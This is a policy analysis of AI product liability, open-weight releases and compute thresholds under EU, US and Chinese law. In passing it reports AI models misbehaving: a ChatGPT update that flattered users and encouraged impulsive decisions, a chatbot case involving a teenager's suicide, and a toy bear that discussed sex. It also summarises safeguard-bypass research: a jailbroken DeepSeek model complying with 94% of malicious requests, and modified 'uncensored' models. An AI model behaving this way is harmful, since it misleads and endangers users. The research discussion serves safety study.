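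Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith reported in August 2026 that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software maker's blog. At least four states have therefore finished. Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria had consulted on a draft, but no government bill had reached its parliament by 4 December. As of August, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

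If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. A judge might read an old reference to movable goods as including hosted software, but a claimant would be less certain of winning than in Germany.

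Older products stay under the old rules, but it is unclear whether this covers a chatbot that launched in 2025 and changes every few weeks. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new law. Where no other safety law sets the test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases one or changes its nature. A developer could try to keep a product under the old rules by writing a very broad risk assessment at launch and later claiming it had foreseen each new ability. That claim would be hard to make if the developer replaced the whole model with a much more capable one.

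Januschewsky thinks the directive matters more to small firms that build their own software than the AI Act does. He is about to offer his first app to other people, and he expects to count as its manufacturer. He sees less risk in the tools he makes only for himself, because he does not put them on the market. He is probably right if those tools can't hurt anyone else. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a business that makes a product for its own use, so a clinic that built a program and used it on patients could not rely on the fact that it never sold the program as a defence.

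### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important U.S. ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal trial court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression within it, such as a claim that a character had expressed a harmful idea. The alleged defects included the app's failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way for users to exclude indecent content. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected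 by the First Amendment.

She drew on an earlier Florida case, Brookes v. Lyft. As Sharkey explains, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver's car argued that the company's app was dangerous because drivers had to look away from the road to answer it. The court let the product claims proceed, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control that risk. The same reasoning applies easily to a host, which can add an age check for every user at once.

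The line between design and expression is much harder to draw inside a language model than in Lyft's app. An age check is clearly part of the design. A sentence in which a character declares its love for a child looks like expression, but the developer's training affected how likely it was. If a claimant may challenge the training, the exception for expression covers very little. If not, a developer could add age checks and reporting buttons without changing the conversations.

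The Garcia ruling decided whether the case could proceed, not whether the app was defective, and other courts don't have to follow it. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered the distinction.

Character.AI changed its product during the litigation. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company also faced questions from regulators and a great deal of bad publicity, so nobody can say how much the litigation contributed to these changes. The ban removes a serious risk for the teenagers the company identifies, though some of them may have moved to other chatbots.

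### The cases and bills of 2026

Few courts have yet ruled clearly for or against Garcia. In the law firm Epstein Becker Green's April 2026 review of recent AI cases, the closest parallel was K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, a social media case. A 20-year-old woman argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had caused her addiction and depression. Meta said its choices about what to show people were protected expression. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let a jury consider the design as the company's own conduct, and on 25 March 2026 the jury found for the woman.

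The K.G.M. verdict was for negligence, although Epstein Becker Green describes it as a jury applying product liability logic to an algorithm. That description fits the focus on design, but Judge Kuhl had ruled out strict product liability claims in the same group of cases in 2023, in the decision that called a product a static thing. K.G.M. therefore supports Garcia's separation of design from expression but rejects its product label. It also shows that a company can lose a design case even if the court doesn't treat its platform as a product.

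Another lawsuit treats ChatGPT as a service. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in March 2026 after someone without a lawyer used the chatbot to conduct litigation. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things, and points out that ChatGPT had passed the bar exam but no state had admitted it as a lawyer. The case was at an early stage in April. If the argument succeeds, a court might compare a chatbot with a competent lawyer or doctor when its developer has avoided product law by calling it a service.

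Legislators have proposed laws to settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class them as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. In New Jersey, Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots and add rules on their content and use of data. According to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, a committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026, two weeks after its introduction, and sent it to another committee. EPIC, a privacy group, helped write the model bill that supporters say A5607 is based on.

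Under either bill, it would be pointless for a company to host its AI system just so that it counts as a service. Neither bill could settle the constitutional question, because calling a chatbot a product would not remove whatever protection the First Amendment gives to its words.

### Did liability lead developers to sell only access?

OpenAI published the full version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019, but offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an API from June 2020. OpenAI said at the time that selling access would help pay for its research, and that an API would let smaller businesses use models too large for most organisations to run. It also said that it could respond to misuse by cutting off access, which it could not do after publishing a model.

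The size of GPT-3 only partly explains why OpenAI sold access to it instead of releasing it. The model had 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's newest data-centre chip in 2020 held 40 gigabytes, so a user would have needed at least nine just to load the model. Many customers wanted hosting for this reason, but OpenAI also withheld the model from universities and companies that had the hardware. The wish for revenue explains this better, since OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 and so was willing to share the technology with a partner that paid. Concern about misuse is also consistent with OpenAI's earlier decision to hold back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months while it looked for signs of harm.

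OpenAI did not give liability as a reason, and there seems to be no direct public evidence that it was a hidden one. The timing does not support the idea either, because American product law did not change significantly between the two releases. It was also not obvious that hosting would reduce OpenAI's legal risk, since a court may expect more of a company that can monitor its model. A lawyer might still have preferred an API because it has terms of use and resembles a service, but companies rarely publish such advice.

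The new directive will provide a modest test of whether European liability was an important reason for hosting models. If it was, some developers should now become less committed to hosting. If they hosted mainly for revenue and control, they will continue and buy more insurance. Most will probably continue, since a subscription brings in money every month and a competitor can't copy a model it never receives.

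### Whether hosting is safer

A company that hosts its model can act on a danger that appears after launch. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, had discussed sex and told testers where to find matches. The bear used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access. If the model had been inside the bear, each family would have had to hear about the problem and take the toy away. FoloToy also withdrew the bear from sale, but brought it back within weeks after what it described as a safety review.

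Hosts can also look for misuse that no customer would report. Anthropic said in the same month that it had caught hackers it linked to the Chinese state using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts and warned the targets. A few of the intrusions had already succeeded, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Monitoring also required Anthropic to analyse what its customers were doing, which many people with legitimate reasons for privacy would dislike.

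The same control lets a developer make a product worse for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because other tests looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Downloaded copies of a model would not have changed with the update, but many people with faulty copies might never have received a repair.

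Less dramatic changes can also cause trouble for businesses that build on a hosted model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The newer version often added formatting marks around its code, which a person would ignore but an automatic system might not, so the code itself was not necessarily worse. Developers now commonly let business customers choose a fixed version, but they usually retire it eventually, and a hospital that had tested that version would then have to test another.

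Outsiders can study a hosted model only by sending it questions, unless the developer gives them more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that this leaves auditors unable to examine the model's internal workings or use the strongest methods for provoking bad behaviour. The developer can also change a hosted model after the audit, whereas a researcher with a downloaded copy can repeat the same test years later. A host can solve much of this problem by giving independent evaluators more access and keeping old versions for them, but the directive requires neither, and it gives a court access to evidence only after someone has been hurt.

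For products used by children or patients, correcting faults quickly is probably more important than letting outsiders inspect the product, provided the host monitors the product for faults. The directive encourages this by making the host pay for defects it leaves uncorrected.

### China's draft export controls

Export control also distinguishes access from delivery, but for a different purpose. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would come under the controls if it installed such a model in a Singapore data centre, but not if it served the same customers from a data centre in China.

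The line makes sense if the aim is to keep the technology in the country, because a foreign customer can query a model without obtaining its parameters. It makes less sense for the draft's other stated aim, preventing misuse, because a user abroad could ask a hosted model for the same dangerous help. The host could at least refuse the request or close the account.

If the final rules keep this distinction, Chinese developers of restricted models will have a reason to serve foreign customers from China. That would send more foreign data to China and leave those customers dependent on a service that the company or the Chinese government could cut off. Some customers may refuse for these reasons. Others may switch to Chinese models that anyone can already download, because the draft exempts public technology.

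## Open code and open weights

Some rules apply only to things that companies sell, so a developer may be able to avoid them by giving software away. The programmer George Hotz tried this in 2016 after the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, questioned a product that his start-up, comma.ai, planned to sell. Few firms explain such decisions in public, but Hotz told reporters what he was doing and why.

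### The cancelled Comma One

The Comma One was meant to add automatic steering and speed control to certain existing cars. It was probably a Level 2 system, since Hotz had said on stage that drivers would not be able to nap while using it (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*). On 27 October 2016, NHTSA sent the company a letter and an order to answer 15 questions. In the letter, the agency "strongly" encouraged Hotz to delay selling the device until he could ensure it was safe (The Truth About Cars, *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, 2016). He had until 10 November to reply or face a $21,000 daily fine (The Truth About Cars, *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request*, 2016). NHTSA also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective (Fortune, 2016).

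Hotz cancelled the product the next day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers". NHTSA had asked only for a delay, and the Eno Center for Transportation thought the agency wanted the same assurance of safety from comma.ai as from everyone else in the industry. A commentary on Robohub, a robotics news site, argued in reply that a tiny start-up could not do the testing that Tesla could, and that some of the questions were hard to answer for a system based entirely on machine learning. Both may be right, since an order that a large carmaker could answer easily might be too much for a small firm. Hotz later accepted that NHTSA's response was reasonable but thought it had come too early. In autoevolution's *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available Online for Free*, he said that he was not even taking pre-orders when the agency demanded things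 like a user manual under oath.

On 30 November comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, and plans for a device to run it. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code* (2016) reported that Hotz mainly wanted to get around federal and state rules. According to Constellation Research's *Is An Open-Source Self-Driving Car System Really a Good Idea?*, he said that NHTSA "only regulates physical products that are sold" and that open-source software was much more like speech. The software's web page described it as "not a product" and for research only. But Hotz told Fortune (2016) that he wanted to make building the kit "as easy as possible for as many people as possible", which seems inconsistent with a research-only purpose.

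NHTSA had already rejected Hotz's view of the law. In a bulletin published that September, NHTSA (2016) said it considered software, including updates that owners install later, to be motor vehicle equipment. The statute it cited covers parts "manufactured or sold" to improve a vehicle, so it may still cover software that a developer gives away. However, the bulletin was not binding, and it did not discuss free code that a car's owner downloads and installs.

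Lawyers were also divided about who would pay for a crash. Most of the lawyers interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who’s Liable for George Hotz’s Self-Driving Software?* thought the user would, because the licence disclaimed all responsibility. Lawrence Rosen, an open-source specialist, said the code was not a product. Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, said he didn't know. Heather Meeker pointed out that someone who gives away light bulbs can still be liable if they explode. Michael Overly added that a disclaimer binds only the person who accepts it, so an injured pedestrian could still sue for negligence. If they were right, publishing the code gave comma.ai a reasonable argument against strict liability but much less protection against a negligence claim.

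NHTSA did not respond to IEEE Spectrum, and it seems to have taken no public action against openpilot since. It may have accepted Hotz's argument, or it may have had more urgent work than pursuing a few hobbyists.

### A dashcam and a download

By October 2017 comma.ai was selling hardware again. Engadget's *Comma AI’s dash cams are a stepping-stone to autonomous driving* (2017) described the Eon, a $700 dashcam for developers. Hotz told The Verge, in an interview that techyes (2017) reproduces, that the Comma One had been a self-driving kit that he cancelled "due to regulations", whereas the Eon was "not designed to drive a car". Accessories connected the Eon to the car's internal network, and he left developers and tinkerers to decide what to do next.

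The company still separates the hardware from the software. It sells a device and the cable that connects it to the car, and the buyer installs openpilot, which supports more than 250 car models, by entering a web address. The finished system is close to what the Comma One was supposed to be, except that the owner completes it. The law, or at least Hotz's understanding of it, clearly changed how the company delivered its AI system, but it had much less effect on what the system did on the road.

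### What is known about openpilot's safety

comma.ai describes openpilot as a Level 2 system and says the driver must pay attention at all times. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, adds that the driver must always be able to take over immediately, and that the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. A camera checks whether the driver is watching the road. The company also runs automatic tests whenever anyone changes the code.

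These precautions may be good. In 2020 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* scored openpilot above GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, partly because it was better at keeping drivers attentive. The post warns users not to disable or weaken the monitoring, but a determined user can do so anyway because the code is open. Under NHTSA's bulletin, a risk from predictable abuse can be a defect, so the company might not be able to put all the blame on that user.

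There appears to be no independent crash rate for openpilot. A lack of reported deaths would be weak evidence of safety unless people had driven a very long way. If a system has caused no deaths in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n deaths per mile (the usual 95 per cent limit). After 100 million miles without a death, the limit would be 3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the American average of about 1.3. Users would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death before the limit fell to that average. They would probably need more to show a benefit, because motorway driving would make openpilot's record look better than it is, as it does Tesla's.

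### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source AI systems, but the law firm Orrick calls the exception "surprisingly limited". Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or fall under the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators (Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*). A company therefore can't free a hiring tool from the high-risk rules by publishing its code. The systems that do qualify, such as spam filters, have few duties under the Act anyway.

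Article 53(2) spares developers of open general-purpose models most of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what the developer trained it on.

The missing documentation can cause problems for companies that build on exempt models. A company that builds a high-risk hiring tool on one must still meet all the duties for its tool, but the model's developer doesn't have to supply the documentation that a commercial developer would. The company can use the weights to run its own tests for bias, but not to find out whether the developer trained the model on biased hiring decisions.

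### Who pays when a company sells an open model

The EU's new product liability directive does not cover free software supplied outside commercial activity. According to its preamble, if a manufacturer builds such software into a product and sells it, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer for a defect in the software, but not against the people who wrote it, because they never placed a product on the market.

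The table shows whom the injured person could claim against if a defect in an open model caused the injury.

| How the model reached the user | Who is liable under the directive |
| --- | --- |
| Volunteers published it and the user ran it directly | Nobody |
| Volunteers published it and a company built it into a product | The company |
| A developer sold it to a company that built it into a product | Both |
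| A developer gave it away to promote its other business, and a company built it into a product | The company, and perhaps the developer |
| A company substantially changed the volunteers' model and sold the result | The company |

Putting the cost on the company that sells the product usually makes sense. The company knows what the product is for, earns money from it and can test the model before using it. Volunteers who had to insure themselves against every possible use would probably publish much less. But if the company is a start-up that goes bankrupt, the injured person may have nobody else to claim against.

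The position of a large developer that gives its model away is much less certain. The European Union directive's definition of supply on the market includes products that a business provides free of charge, and its preamble treats software exchanged for personal data as commercial. Under the preamble, uploading software to an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. A firm that publishes a model so that people will rent its servers could call the release a gift to the public, while a claimant could call it advertising. The preamble also states that "mere source code" is not a product, so a developer might argue that a file of weights isn't one either. That argument looks weak, because a user can run the weights, and the directive covers harm that software causes when it runs.

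comma.ai's arrangement would raise a similar question if openpilot injured someone in the EU. Like the toymaker with a remote chatbot, comma.ai would be liable for software that it supplied or agreed to, but not merely for making installation technically possible. It could say that the buyer chose the software. However, it develops openpilot itself and tells buyers how to install it, so a court might well treat the device and the software as one product.

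### Open-washing and the Llama licence

Companies engage in open-washing when they call a model open but withhold much of what makes openness useful. Yew and colleagues list ways to do this, such as withholding documentation, adding restrictive licence terms, or publishing a model that is too expensive for most people to run. The AI Act makes open-washing easier because it doesn't precisely define a free and open-source licence. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that this imprecision encourages "openish" systems.

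In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published non-binding guidelines on which models it would accept as open. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying.

| Compatible with the exemption | Not compatible with the exemption |
| --- | --- |
| Requiring users to credit the developer | Allowing only research or non-commercial use |
| Requiring modified versions to carry similar terms | Requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users |
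| Selling optional support or a premium version | Charging companies but not academics |
| Checking users' identity for security | Collecting personal data for commercial purposes |
| Proportionate limits on dangerous uses | Offering the model only on a website that charges or shows advertisements |

The best-known restricted licence is the one Meta uses for its Llama models. A company must ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. This clause affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals, but the guidelines list such a limit as disqualifying. Meta could satisfy that part of the guidelines by deleting the clause. It kept the limit in the Llama 4 licence, but that licence dates from April 2025, three months before the guidelines, so it is weak evidence of how Meta would respond to them.

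Meta's terms also do not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the Llama 4 models directly, although they may use products that others build with them. Meta had said in 2024 that it would keep such models out of the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The main dispute at the time was about training on Europeans' personal data, which the open-source exemption does not help resolve.

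The guidelines still allow some kinds of open-washing. A developer need not publish its training data or training code, and a model can qualify even if only a few companies have the hardware to run it. Because the guidelines accept paid premium versions, a developer can also publish a weaker model and sell access to a better one. That may be fair, since the weaker model is still useful to other people.

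A developer that passes the Commission's test may still be liable for injuries. The exemption from paperwork depends on whether people must pay for the model, but liability under the directive depends on whether the developer supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model and sells optional support could therefore qualify for the exemption and still face strict liability.

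### Other reasons to open a model

The AI Act's exemption cannot easily explain why large companies began publishing their models. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. The European Parliament had proposed an open-source exemption the month before, but the proposal excluded models like Llama 2. Kazeeva traces the wording of the final exemption for open systems to the political agreement of December 2023. Meta might have hoped for favourable treatment, but its commercial reasons were stronger.

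Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described some of the company's reasons for publishing its models in a public letter in 2024. Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so it loses less revenue by publishing them than OpenAI would. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones. If many developers build on Llama, Meta benefits from their improvements and can adopt tools designed for it.

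Publishing a good model also makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Yew and colleagues mention this practice, sometimes called "AI dumping", as one way the exemption could help large firms stay dominant, even though the Act is supposed to help small ones. But customers gain from lower prices, at least while the competition lasts, and a small company can use the same free model to compete with Meta.

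Recruitment is another motive for openness. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that publishing its work earned the company respect and made it attractive to join. comma.ai pays outsiders for improvements to openpilot and advertises jobs on the software's web page. So even in Hotz's case, openness had benefits besides avoiding regulation, and these may explain why comma.ai has kept the code open for so long.

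Kazeeva thinks the AI Act may discourage open-source projects in Europe because its exemptions are narrow and unclear, but she bases this on a reading of the law rather than a count of projects. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face and found that only a tiny share of model cards mentioned the Act, so most people who publish models there may not be thinking about it. A better test would be whether developers dropped restrictive licence terms soon after the July 2025 guidelines, and whether they did so more often for models that stood to gain the exemption.

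### Outside scrutiny and local control

Anyone with a model's weights can test it without asking the developer. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it ran on its own servers. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This difference is due more to how the companies trained their models than to openness. But open weights let the American government investigate a Chinese model thoroughly without the company's cooperation.

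Researchers can also look inside an open model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general. They traced much of the change in an open Qwen model to one pattern in its internal activity, and removing that pattern greatly reduced the bad behaviour.

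Local control matters most to organisations with confidential data. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building, and it can keep using the version it has tested. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley et al., 2025) found that an open model need not give worse advice. The open model Llama 3.1 included the correct diagnosis in 70 per cent of 70 difficult cases, compared with 64 per cent for the proprietary GPT-4. However, the cases came from a medical journal, and the study did not test whether either model improved the care of real patients.

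### Removed safeguards and lost copies

Anyone who is free to alter a model can also remove its safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined more than 8,000 modified releases of open language models and tested 20 of them. The original models complied with 19 per cent of unsafe requests on average, and the altered ones with 80 per cent. Some of the answers would not have helped anyone do harm, and some people alter models to avoid unnecessary refusals. But once a developer has published the weights, it can't rely on refusals to protect the public.

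The evidence of harm is clearer for image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators that people had adapted to depict particular individuals, 96 per cent of them women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Many of the variants were intended for making sexual images without consent. Websites can remove such files, but not the copies that people have already saved.

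The AI Act does little to make those who alter a model responsible for it. The European Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. As a rough guide rather than a strict rule, it asks whether they used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion words and word fragments, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion. Removing safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that. Someone who alters a model and gives it away for no commercial reason would usually also fall outside the liability directive, though other laws, including criminal law, may still apply.

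A regulator has much less control over an open model than a hosted one. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the market. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but if it has published the weights, it can only take down its own copy. People who had downloaded Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 could keep using them after the owners withdrew the models.

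The developer also doesn't see how people use the downloaded copies. Anthropic could ban the hackers it caught using Claude, but the developer of an open model would probably never have noticed them. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 computers in 130 countries were running open models that strangers could reach over the internet. Most of the computers' owners probably meant no harm, and some may not have known that the models were exposed. But no company could monitor all of those computers for misuse or shut them down.

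These dangers depend on what an altered model lets people do that they could not do already. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered model was still less capable than o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but the method is sensible because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. Comparing each new model only with other open models is riskier, because every release can look like a small step even if several together make a large difference.

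Developers may be able to build safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for small models. These models were much better than models with conventional safeguards at resisting later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Nobody can yet be sure that the method would work as well on much larger models.

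For most small models, the benefits of outside testing and local use probably outweigh the added danger, though the image generators show that even a modest model can do serious harm. The case for caution is stronger for the most capable models, because a developer that misjudges the risk can't take the release back. The AI Act's exemption for less powerful models reflects that risk poorly, because it depends on the licence, the price and what the developer publishes. A developer therefore gains nothing extra from the exemption by filtering its training data.

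## General-purpose labels and compute thresholds

The AI Act's duties also depend on the purpose a developer states for its product and on the amount of computation used to train it. A developer has some control over both. One that sells a program for marking pupils' work will face the Act's high-risk duties, while one that offers a general-purpose model faces a different and mostly lighter set, with additional duties for the models that took the most computation to train. California and New York have also based their AI laws on training computation.

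### A tutor and a general assistant

In education, the Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, place them at a level or catch them cheating. The Act takes the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Suppose two companies build products on the same model. The first sells schools a maths tutor that marks each pupil's work and chooses the next lesson. From December 2027, it will have to manage the tutor's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The second company sells a general assistant. A teacher pastes in the same pupil's work and asks for a mark and a suggested lesson. If the second company has never offered the assistant for marking, it can argue that its product is not high-risk, although the pupil may get the same mark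 from either product.

Yew and colleagues expect firms to exploit this difference by presenting educational AI as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. They argue that even the strictest duties for general-purpose models are lighter than those for high-risk systems, and that a firm using the general-purpose label could reach just as many pupils. The two sets of duties also address different dangers. For example, testing whether a model helps with biological weapons does not show whether it marks dyslexic pupils fairly.

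A firm that labels its model general-purpose can face the duties for high-risk systems as well as those for general-purpose models, because the Act regulates both the model and any system built on it, including a chatbot. A company that advertises its chatbot to schools as an exam marker has given the system a high-risk purpose, whatever it calls the underlying model. A company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties would be safer selling the chatbot to schools without mentioning marking and letting teachers discover that use.

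### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. A school that makes marking an official use of the assistant may therefore take on the provider's duties. The assistant's developer would normally have to give the school information and technical help, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can leave the school responsible for assessing a model whose training data it has never seen. If individual teachers use the assistant for marking without telling anyone, it is unclear whether the school has changed the purpose, and probably nobody will carry out the provider's duties.

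A separate test decides who is responsible for an altered model. As with open models, someone who alters a model becomes a provider only if the alteration takes more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If they don't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that a new provider's duties cover only the modification. It also says that the test never applies to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) counts as part of the same model.

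Very few companies will reach that line. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of lesson material takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. If training the original model took 10^25 operations, the line is more than 5,000 times higher than that. The line also rises with the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning that takes 4 × 10^22 operations makes a company a provider if it starts from a model trained with 10^23 operations, but not if it starts from a more capable one trained with 10^25.

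Prompting can change a product's behaviour a great deal, but it involves no training, so it can never count under the one-third test. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, by writing instructions for the model rather than training it further. The company said this let it respond quickly to students' feedback, though it made the model's behaviour somewhat inconsistent. That is a good engineering reason, and OpenAI would have remained the model's provider either way. A start-up that only prompts someone else's model can be sure that the one-third test doesn't make it the model's provider. But if it sells a marking service under its own name, the high-risk rules still treat it as the provider of that system, even if it contributed only a page of instructions.

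### Which computation counts

The European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so its provider must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it is equally capable, so providers gain less by staying just below the threshold.

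California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations used in training. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when it releases a new one. The heaviest duties apply if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the National Law Review. New York's law also uses 10^26, and Illinois has passed its own frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

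These rules count different things, which matters most when a company distils a model by training a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The small model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The large model generated 1 trillion of those 15 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^24 operations.

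| Computation | Operations | Towards the EU's 10^25 | Towards California's 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the small model | 9 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing text for it to learn from | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the large model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Not mentioned | Probably only if the small model is a cut-down version of the large one |
| Answering users' questions | Grows with use | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
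| Total for the small model | | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |

The EU column includes compute from pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as listed in the Act's preamble, which puts the small model just over the EU threshold. The company could bring the total down to 9.8 × 10^24, back under the threshold, by having the large model write 400 billion tokens instead of 1 trillion and using human text for the rest, but this would not necessarily make the model safer.

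California's count includes fine-tuning, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the law, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Even with both included, the small model is far below 10^26 operations. The company remains a frontier developer because it trained the large model, but it doesn't have to publish a frontier report on the small one, even if customers can do nearly as much with it. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2025 by passing a bill that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

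Developers can keep computation out of the count by moving it from training to use. If the small model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the answer takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. A billion such answers a day would take 2 × 10^25 operations daily, more than the model's entire training. In the EU, this computation does count if the developer saves the answers and trains the next model on them.

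Fixed thresholds also become less meaningful over time. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to achieve today would take 10^25 about four and a half years from now.

That change may already be well advanced. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish wrote only "most". Even so, a law meant for the most capable models now appears to miss some of them.

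### Whether models cluster below the lines

No published study appears to have found AI models clustering just below a threshold, as Japanese cars clustered at the weights where fuel targets became easier. Such clustering is hard to detect because few models are above 10^25 and nobody outside the companies can measure training computation accurately enough. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, The Stack reports that Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. With estimates this uncertain, researchers can't tell whether one of those 126 models is 5 per cent below the threshold.

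Estimates for individual models can also be badly wrong. The commenter on McCandlish's figures had guessed that one series of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. A researcher using the earlier guess would have placed those models well above California's threshold.

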